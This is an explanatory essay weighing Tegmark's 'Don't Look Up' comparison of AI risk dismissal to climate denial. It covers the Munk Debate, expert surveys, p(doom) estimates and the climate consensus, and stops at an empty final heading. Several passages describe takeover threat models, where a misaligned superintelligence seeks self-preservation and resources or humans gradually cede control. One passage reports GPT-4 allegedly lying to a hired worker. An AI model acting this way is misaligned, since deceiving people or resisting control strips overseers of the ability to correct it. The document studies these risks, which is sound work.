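# Is dismissing AI extinction risk comparable to climate denial or "Don't Look Up" complacency?

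## What Tegmark compared, and where the argument was made

In April 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark compared humanity's response to advanced artificial intelligence with the plot of *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satirical film in which astronomers find a comet on course for Earth and most of the world shrugs. He made the comparison in a TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), in which AI is the comet. Tegmark wrote that many AI researchers think it could drive humanity extinct, and that the most influential responses have been "a combination of denial, mockery, and resignation". Because the film is a satire about climate change, the comparison also likens people who dismiss the danger from AI to people who dismiss global warming, and several well-known AI scientists think that likeness does not fit them.

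Two of those scientists faced Tegmark and an ally in a public debate that June. Tegmark is a Swedish American professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks such as nuclear war and AI. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Max Tegmark*, a TIME interview from that September. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reports that in August 2025 he still held the MIT post and was the institute's president.

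Yoshua Bengio argued on Tegmark's side, against Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists their posts at the time. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute; Mitchell was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems; and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and a professor at New York University. LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*. Bengio and LeCun have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind present AI. They took opposite sides in the debate, unlike the astronomers in the film, who stand together against everyone else.

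### The film and the essay

In Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up*, scientists have a workable plan to deflect a comet, but it loses out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists, political expediency and people who deny the comet exists. Some characters want the comet to keep coming because it contains valuable minerals. The technology site Futurism describes the film as "one big metaphor for climate change". Tegmark says many of his scientific colleagues adored it after years of having their warnings ignored. He agrees that it was meant to be about climate change, but finds it "an even better parody" of the reaction to AI.

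The essay opens with a thought experiment in which astronomers discover a large asteroid heading for Earth, and half of all astronomers give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. (Tegmark says "asteroid" throughout, even for the film's comet.) One would expect a deflection mission soon. Tegmark then makes the comparison with AI, citing a 2022 survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. One would expect a comparable effort to steer AI in a safer direction, but Tegmark sees none.

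The asteroid represents superintelligence, which the essay defines as general intelligence far beyond the human level. The step before it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do most intellectual tasks that humans can. Tegmark's definition explicitly includes AI development among those tasks, which matters because a machine that can do AI research can design a better machine, which can then design a better one again. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Each round of improvement takes human researchers years but might take machines weeks or hours, and Tegmark argues that only the laws of physics set the final limit.

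The danger comes from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, rather than from speed alone. Such a system could be dangerous without malice or consciousness. Humans wiped out the West African black rhino because they were smarter and wanted its habitat and horns, not because they hated rhinos. A superintelligent system with almost any open-ended goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help it reach the goal, and humanity could perish as a side effect it had no way to foresee.

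Extinction is the worst case of what writers on the subject call existential risk, which also includes any loss so severe and permanent that humanity never recovers its prospects. The wider sense matters here because Tegmark sees more than one route to disaster. In a 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, he added malicious use (a would-be mass killer with an obedient superintelligence) and competition. Companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI would beat those that do not, until humans no longer ran anything. The asteroid is a fair picture of a misaligned superintelligence arriving from outside human control, but a poor one of the competitive route, which has no moment of impact because people give up control gradually, through decisions that each look sensible.

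### Thirteen replies to an asteroid

Most of the essay goes through thirteen popular responses to AI, each under a mock headline about the asteroid. Tegmark does not group them, but they fall roughly into rejecting the danger, delaying, and accepting the danger without acting on it.

Five of the responses reject the danger. "There is no asteroid" stands for the view that AGI is impossible because intelligence can exist only in brains. Tegmark calls this carbon chauvinism, replies that intelligence is information processing in any material, and invites its defenders to name publicly the tasks that AI will never do. "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" is aimed at people who talk as if progress would halt at AGI. "The asteroid will almost stop" is aimed at experts who doubt that AI could improve itself quickly, often because they think large language models (systems like GPT-4, trained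 on huge amounts of text) are bad candidates for it. Tegmark answers that Good's argument never assumed the design would stay the same, and that humans became far more capable by inventing printing and universities while their brains stayed the same. "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" covers the claims that AI cannot have goals and that more intelligent beings are kinder. Tegmark asks whether the claim about goals would comfort someone being chased by a heat-seeking missile. He responds to "We've already taken all necessary precautions" by listing four things that the industry had done, although conventional wisdom once warned against doing them with powerful AI: teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet, giving the public a programming interface to it, and starting an arms race.

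One argument for delay is that "It won't hit us for a long time." Its classic version is a 2016 quip by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who likened worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark responds by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now expected it in 20 or fewer. Another argument for delay is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias, surveillance and job losses. Tegmark wants more attention to all of these but sees no reason why they should draw attention away from the larger threat.

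The remaining six would let the asteroid hit. "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" represents people who want what it would bring. "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" mocks the objection that a pause would hand the lead to China. Tegmark answers that nobody wins a race that ends in losing control. "Don't talk about the asteroid" covers companies that fear regulation and researchers who fear for their funding. The last three are that humanity deserves its fate, that machines are its natural successors, and that the outcome is inevitable, so there is no point in trying to prevent it.

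Sorted this way, the items on the list differ more than their headlines suggest. Climate denial means rejecting a finding that the evidence firmly supports, so only the first five items and the claim about timing could count as denial in that sense. A person who says "But China" may accept everything said about the danger and disagree about strategy. Someone who welcomes machine successors disagrees about what is worth preserving. The asteroid comparison is good satire and makes all of them look equally foolish, but it hides that they would need quite different answers.

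### The Munk Debate

The four scientists debated before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The resolution was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Tegmark and Bengio argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, and the group then had about 40 minutes of open discussion before closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

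Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths tried a show of hands, provisionally declared a draw and promised to email ticket holders a ballot. Karl von Wendt's LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives a first result of 61% in favour, and a reader's comment below it gives the final tally of 64% to 36%. Consistent with that tally, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a 3% swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

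Very little follows from this. As von Wendt notes, outsiders don't know how many people answered the email, and a three-point gap could come from who replied. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net shift, and more people may have switched in both directions. The wording of the resolution was also a problem. *Munk Debate on AI*, another LessWrong post, quotes Tegmark on stage: "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." LeCun's position was that "the risk is negligible". A listener who put the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably have voted either way.

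Tegmark's best-known use of the film in connection with the debate comes from his interview with The Hub, which Griffiths recorded beforehand. Tegmark said he had not expected "so much denialism like in the movie Don't Look Up". He then gave examples of people who have no idea how the systems work, or how soon superhuman AI will come, but are sure that nobody should worry. He was complaining about confidence without knowledge, which is slightly different from refusing to accept what is known.

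Bengio made a milder comparison in the same set of interviews, based on slow institutions rather than denial. He said he would worry now even if superhuman AI were 20 years off, because the world has taken decades "to do not much against climate change".

During the rebuttals, a speaker compared AI companies with fossil fuel companies that hid the damage they did for the sake of profit, and gave this as a reason for governments to step in, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. The summary doesn't name the speaker, but it was almost certainly Bengio, because the same rebuttal contains a point about safety proposals that *Munk Debate on AI* quotes from him, and a viewer commenting on von Wendt's post remembers him bringing up oil companies. The summary doesn't mention the film. Mitchell seems to have likened the alarm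 about AI to calls for halting vaccines because of unfounded speculation about their risks.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of the jokes, the reasoning of the essay comes to this:

1. Many experts see a serious chance that AI will cause human extinction.
2. If as many astronomers gave such a warning about an asteroid, humanity would act urgently.
3. Nothing relevant separates the two cases.
4. Humanity's actual response to AI is denial and neglect.
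5. So the response is irrational.

In the film, astronomers give the warning and humanity does not act. If the satire is true to life, people would neglect an asteroid as well, and the second step is false as a prediction. It has to mean that urgent action would be the *right* response to such a warning. Hardly anyone disputes that, and it is all the argument needs.

Critics who distrust surveys of AI researchers, or who give such guesses little weight, dispute the first premise. LeCun and Mitchell mainly dispute the third. Mitchell regards the extinction scenarios as speculation, while an astronomer's 10% would rest on a measured orbit. LeCun argues that people build AI, unlike an asteroid, so engineers can make it safe or leave it unbuilt. As he told The Hub, "we have agency in building it". Tegmark used an asteroid as his example of an emergency, but by von Wendt's account LeCun used one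 as an example of a very small risk, saying the risk from AI was as low as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. One commenter remembers Tegmark quantifying the asteroid risk as one in 100 million.

People who stress the benefits of AI reject the third premise too. Deflecting a real asteroid only requires paying for the mission, while holding back AI might also mean forgoing cures for disease. Tegmark grants that the upside is huge if the system is aligned. This difference doesn't arise in the film, because its comet contains valuable minerals that would be lost if it were deflected.

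The fourth premise, that the world responds with denial and neglect, is the one most likely to become outdated. Researchers who work on bias or disinformation never agreed that it described them. Tegmark himself softened it in June 2023, when he told The Hub that attitudes were changing "in a really encouraging way" and pointed to a new statement on extinction risk signed by Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Yet he returned to the film comparison in the September interview, and in August 2025 he was saying that AI companies "still have no plan" to keep control. These remarks are consistent if denial has faded but neglect has not, in which case "complacency" is the more accurate word.

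Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion leaves unclear who is being irrational. Tegmark writes that AI company leaders have the best intentions and that "No player can pause alone", because commercial and geopolitical rivals would carry on. Each leader might then be acting reasonably given what the others do, even though the outcome is terrible for everybody. That would be a grave failure of humanity as a whole, but it would not show that any particular person who dismisses the risk is reasoning like a climate denier.

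## Whether experts agree about AI as they do about climate

Tegmark bases his comparison on the claim that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. That is close to right for the researchers who responded, although none of them answered exactly that question. Even if the figure were exact, expert agreement in the two fields would not be equivalent, because climate scientists agree in a different way and about a different kind of claim.

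### The survey behind the number

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 738 of them (17%) responded, some only in part.

For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 14%. Almost half (48%) gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero.

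To find out what people meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts gave some respondents one of two more explicit questions. Some estimated how likely AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated how likely the same outcome is to come about because humans cannot control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be noise, or could reflect the common tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one.

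Tegmark's "half" matches both the 48% and the control version's median, but his sentence omits that every version of the question includes outcomes short of extinction. Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, concedes this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method from October 2025. She mentions some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. "Existential risk" would have been a more accurate label than "extinction".

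### The dispute over the sample

Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim in spring 2023, shortly before she debated Tegmark, and was not convinced by the survey. Sundin was blunter in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, naming Tegmark among the people repeating something untrue. The most damaging complaint was that only 149 people answered the general extinction question and 162 the version about control. Half of 162 is 81 people, a small number to represent a whole field.

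Grace replies that the groups were small by design. AI Impacts wanted to ask many questions without making the survey too long, so it assigned most questions to random subsets of respondents, which makes the answers noisier but doesn't bias them. She also argues that unconcerned people did not quit partway through, since 95% of those who answered anything in the 2023 round reached the final page. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Most tellingly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, which a higher response rate among worried people can't explain.

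This mostly answers the complaint about 149 and 162, but Grace's completion figures come from 2023, and Tegmark was citing the 2022 survey, in which more answers were missing. Only 559 of its 738 respondents answered the question that produced the 48%. Even on the pessimistic assumption that all the others would have said less than 10%, the share would fall only to about 36%.

The response rate remains a weakness, though Grace points out that 15%, the rate in 2023, is respectable for a survey sent to some 20,000 people. She could check for some kinds of bias. Women responded less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia also responded less often but gave higher risks. These effects are small and partly cancel out. It is harder to measure the bias from people who decline because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association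 for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Other critics in the article object that AI Impacts has taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk. Grace answers that she has written at length against the case for AI extinction.

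A bigger problem is that the estimates depend on how the question is framed. In a separate study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. Grace notes that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would round to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. This is a fair defence of the survey's median. Still, an astronomer's estimate of the chance of an asteroid impact would not change a millionfold because someone asked for it as a fraction.

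It is also unclear whether the answers contain any information. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 round and regretted it, because the questions specified no mechanism by which extinction would happen. Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis. Grace's best evidence is that people who have barely considered the matter give the same median as people who have. This suggests that the survey is not badly skewed, but 5% may also just be how a scientist writes "unlikely, though I can't rule it out".

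*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, adds to this doubt. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Tegmark's warning that AI would seek self-preservation and resources. Many experts are therefore judging the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it. This makes their estimates less informed, and the estimates could be too low or too high as a result.

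Grace claims only that the survey shows some people who work in AI do worry about extinction. People used to say that none did, which would reassure the public if it were true.

### What later surveys found

The 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. On the question about long-run outcomes, the share of respondents giving at least 10% to "extremely bad" fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The shares were higher on the explicit extinction questions: 47% for the general version, 51% for the control version and 41% for a new version limited to the next 100 years. The control version had 661 answers, four times as many as before, and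 about half were again 10% or more. This is a better reply to the complaint about 162 people than any argument about sampling. Tegmark's "half" is at the top of the range, so "between two fifths and a half" would be a fairer summary.

Some other answers in the same survey seem to conflict with those figures. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give more priority to safety research. One person could consistently hold all these views by thinking that the public fears the wrong things and that a 5% chance of catastrophe deserves more work, but scientists who had spotted an asteroid heading for Earth would probably not answer this way.

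A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, similarly observes that machine learning researchers show far less concern in public than one would expect if half of them believed in a 10% risk. A commenter replied that survey answers may not reflect considered beliefs. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon".

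Researchers at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and found much less alarm. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The survey also asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers no, reporting that only about 3% of 3,718 replies named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 10% for misuse. Another 4% named alignment and control.

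The UCL result shows that extinction is not the first concern most researchers think of. It is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because a researcher who gives it a 5% chance might sensibly name something more likely as the main worry. According to Grace, only 4% of the people UCL contacted took part, so anyone who rejects the AI Impacts surveys over their response rate should reject this one too.

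Forecasting exercises tend to give lower figures, which vary with who is asked. Grace and colleagues report that in a tournament Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, put it at 0.38%.

The newest surveys cover catastrophes short of extinction. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement about the danger may therefore come from different expectations of how fast AI will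 progress.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the result has little bearing on extinction.

Opinion about what to do may have moved further. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

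### Individual estimates

Some advocates describe all this as agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, and cites the 38% figure among its evidence. But well-known researchers' own estimates are far from a consensus. The table draws on that proposal and four other collections and reports: *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

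| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | "Doom", loosely defined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
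| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI turning out catastrophic | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | The Jerusalem Post |
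| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", loosely defined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

These estimates aren't a representative sample, because people who volunteer a number tend to be people who worry about the subject. They also cover different events over different periods. Axios notes that a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Even so, Bengio's and LeCun's estimates differ by a factor of at least 2,000.

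### What climate scientists agree on

The well-known consensus in climate science is that humans are causing the present warming. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011. About two thirds took no position on the cause. Of those that did, 97% endorsed human causation. Critics focused on the two thirds that took no position, much as Tegmark's critics focused on the 162. But Cook's team had also asked researchers to rate their own papers, and of the papers rated as taking a position, 97% again endorsed human causation. For *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (2021), Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry examined a random sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012 and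 found four that were sceptical.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews this research, took decades to become so sure. In 1995 it wrote of a "discernible human influence" on the climate. As physical evidence accumulated, it rated the claim that human activity was the main cause of recent warming as likely in 2001, very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal". Doubting the human role now means denying an established finding, which was not the case in 1990.

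Climate scientists have no comparable consensus on whether climate change could end humanity. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored" and asked for more research on warming of 3°C or more. They did not report that climate scientists expect either outcome. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied in the same journal that researchers already rely heavily on extreme emissions scenarios. The philosopher Toby Ord is one of the few people to have compared the climate and AI risks numerically. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for misaligned AI.

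The comparison with climate denial conflates these two propositions. Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that humans cause warming, but the comparison treats this as agreement about extinction. Nobody would call a climate scientist a denier for accepting human-caused warming but thinking extinction very unlikely, so it would be odd to hold LeCun to a stricter standard for doubting that AI will cause extinction. However, experts do appear more worried about extinction from AI than from warming. It is easy to find AI researchers who give it a 5% or 10% chance, and nothing suggests that climate scientists commonly say the same about warming.

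### Why disagreement is not reassurance

An outsider who rejects a result that nearly every specialist reports has to explain how all of them went wrong. But AI experts' estimates of extinction risk run from almost zero to almost certain, so most of them must be far from the truth, whatever it is, and an outsider can't defer to them all at once. The 5% median is the middle of that wide distribution, not a conclusion the field reached together. LeCun's 0.01% is therefore an outlying opinion, but it contradicts no established result.

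Being confident in such an opinion is harder to justify. Suppose someone's own analysis puts the risk at practically zero, but they allow a 10% chance that the colleagues who say "10%" have judged better. Their overall estimate should then be about 1% (a tenth of 10%). To get down to 0.01%, they would have to give those colleagues no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of having judged better. That is a lot of confidence that Bengio, Hinton and roughly two fifths of the researchers who answered in 2023 have judged worse. The same arithmetic applies to Yampolskiy, whose estimate can't go much above 90% if he gives the sceptics a 10% chance of being right that the risk is near zero.

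A sceptic can answer that uninformed guesses deserve no weight, since a thousand of them are no better than one. This objection has some force against most of the survey answers, because many respondents had thought little about the subject. It has less force against researchers who have studied the danger for years and still disagree. It also doesn't support a figure of 0.01%. If nobody can estimate the risk, the sceptic needs a separate reason to think it is tiny.

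## Whether the evidence for AI extinction risk resembles that of climate science

Mitchell and LeCun both argue that the risk is tiny, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. Mitchell doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence in the foreseeable future, while LeCun expects that people will build one and that it will be safe. Evidence against one view does not necessarily weaken the other.

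### Mitchell's case and LeCun's

Before the debate, Mitchell told The Hub that current AI systems "have no agency of their own" and are tools that people use, sometimes harmfully. Her example was a press story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and had lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into the episode and found that a person had typed every prompt, suggested the hiring site and carried out each step for GPT-4, which could not access the web.

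On stage, according to Video Highlight, she called the extinction scenarios "unfounded speculations" and said it was a fallacy to imagine a superintelligence with no common sense. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would know that someone who asks it to fix climate change does not want humanity wiped out. She also recalled that people had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 60s. The only scenario she found at all plausible was a malicious group using AI, and she thought society's many layers of institutions would stop it.

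The point about common sense is the weakest of these. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* replied that such a machine could understand what people want and not care. The argument from resilience is better, at least when the threat is terrorists. It is weaker if the institutions themselves gradually hand their decisions to AI, though Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would become capable enough for that.

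LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He said that asking in 2023 how to make superhuman AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. In his view, engineers would start with a system about as smart as a mouse, run it in a sealed-off computing environment, check its behaviour and only then make it smarter. Fixed objectives and safety constraints would control what it did. He argued that AI would have no drive to dominate, because humans got theirs from evolving as a social species, and that orangutans lack the drive because they did not evolve that way. If some people misused AI, the far more numerous good people would have better AI. If safety proved impossible, he expected that nobody would build superhuman AI, just as nobody built nuclear-powered cars.

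Aviation's safety record supports some of this. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the text of a debate speech by a neural network researcher who sides with LeCun, cites a figure that flying was about 200 times more likely to kill a passenger in 1930 than forty years later. But engineers made flying safer partly by studying crashes. Tegmark answered in the debate that gradual refinement may work for weaker technologies but not for one as powerful as superhuman intelligence. LeCun also admitted that nobody had built his proposed design, "so we don't know if it works".

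His low estimate also has the problem that it already assumes the precautions will succeed. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes this point with asteroids. If everyone were certain that a mission would deflect an asteroid, the chance of impact would be near zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would raise it again. LeCun's estimate therefore can't justify skipping the "arduous" engineering he says is necessary. It can count only against a pause or outside controls, and only for someone who trusts developers to do that engineering.

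### What counts as evidence in each field

Mitchell's demand for scientific evidence implies a contrast between AI and climate science, though neither critic drew it in the Hub interviews. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* draws it explicitly, saying that climate change and nuclear war have "a proven threat model and clear evidence" while the case for AI risk depends on theoretical scenarios.

Scientists modelled climate change long before most of the warming occurred. Around 1860, John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how much a doubling of the gas would warm the planet. His answer of 5 to 6°C was too high (the best current estimate is about 3°C), but it was specific enough for later measurements to correct. Carbon dioxide has since risen to about 50% above its pre-industrial level, and the decade to 2020 was about 1.1°C warmer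 than the late nineteenth century.

Climate models have also passed tests that they could have failed. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Scientists later observed the stratosphere cooling. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations, or 14 after adjusting for wrong guesses about emissions. This is evidence of human-caused warming, not of extinction, so *Is AI an Existential Risk?* overstates the contrast by calling climate change a proven existential risk.

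Asteroid warnings rest on even simpler physics. A telescope in Chile first detected asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and astronomers soon realised that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity. The first weeks of observations fit many slightly different orbits. Astronomers used computers to project these orbits to 2032, and the chance of impact was roughly the share in which the asteroid hit Earth. NASA's estimate passed 1% in late January 2025, reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell to about 0.004% within a week.

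The chance rose because better observations narrowed the asteroid's possible positions, not because its course had changed. Suppose, to simplify, that those positions form an evenly filled line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, sits somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres with Earth still on it, so the chance rises to 3%. Then the line shortens again, Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. The European Space Agency did its own calculation and got a peak of 2.8%, so the two teams nearly agreed.

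Astronomers can even estimate the danger from large asteroids they have not found. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of big ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI extinction risk are guesswork, because no past events are similar enough to calculate a frequency from and no theory predicts technological progress and governance the way physics predicts orbits. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, grouped AI with other things that people have plausibly alleged could cause extinction, such as asteroids, supernovas and bioweapons. The weighted average risk for that group was about 0.005%, or 1 in 18,500. Comparing AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species instead gives a far higher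 number, and there is no agreed way to choose between the comparisons.

More data may not settle the matter as it did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a LessWrong post, uses Bayes' rule to explain why. Under that rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is under one theory than under the other. Another year without a catastrophe is about equally likely whether AI is safe or will turn deadly later, so the multiplier is close to 1 and people's estimates barely change. The same event can even move their estimates in opposite directions. If a new model finds many unknown security holes, a pessimist sees evidence that AI's abilities are growing faster than our control over it, while an optimist sees a warning that will prompt governments to act.

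The post is right about uneventful years, but it goes too far in suggesting that even a thousand of them would leave opinions unchanged. The case for danger depends on intermediate claims, such as that training produces goals nobody intended and that a system will act on them against its makers' wishes. Researchers can test those claims on current models. The results are evidence about the risk, though they don't establish the probability of extinction.

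### Who has to prove what

Tegmark and Bengio reply that a danger without precedent can't show up in the record beforehand. If the proof has to be an actual case, it will come too late. Bengio told The Hub that the ingredients still missing from AI might take a few years to find or might take decades, "but can we take a chance?" In the debate he seems also to have answered the charge of pure speculation. Nobody has evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, he said, but everyone can see AI systems getting more intelligent. (The philosopher Bertrand Russell used an orbiting teapot as an example of a claim that nobody can disprove and nobody need believe.)

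Both would therefore put the burden of proof on developers. Tegmark's model is drug regulation, in which a company must persuade experts at the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe before selling it. He told The Hub that this rule came about because self-regulation had failed and medicines had killed many people.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of defending their risk estimates, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They prefer policies that would do good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. But they also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which, as a reader objected, is a confident forecast about something they say can't be forecast.

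*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts as a way to see who is consistently right about AI progress. This is a good reason to forecast progress, but it helps less with extinction, because Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting a habit of exaggerating very rare risks would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

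The comparison with medicine also has limits. Drug trials work because most harms appear in a few thousand volunteers, and doctors know what to measure. No equivalent trial exists for superintelligence, so a strict demand for proof would amount to a ban until someone invents such a trial. Tegmark might welcome that, but it is a much bigger request than "treat AI like drugs" suggests. A sensible rule would require more evidence for more burdensome measures. Testing a model before release would need little justification, far less than stopping a whole line of research.

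### How small a risk is worth acting on

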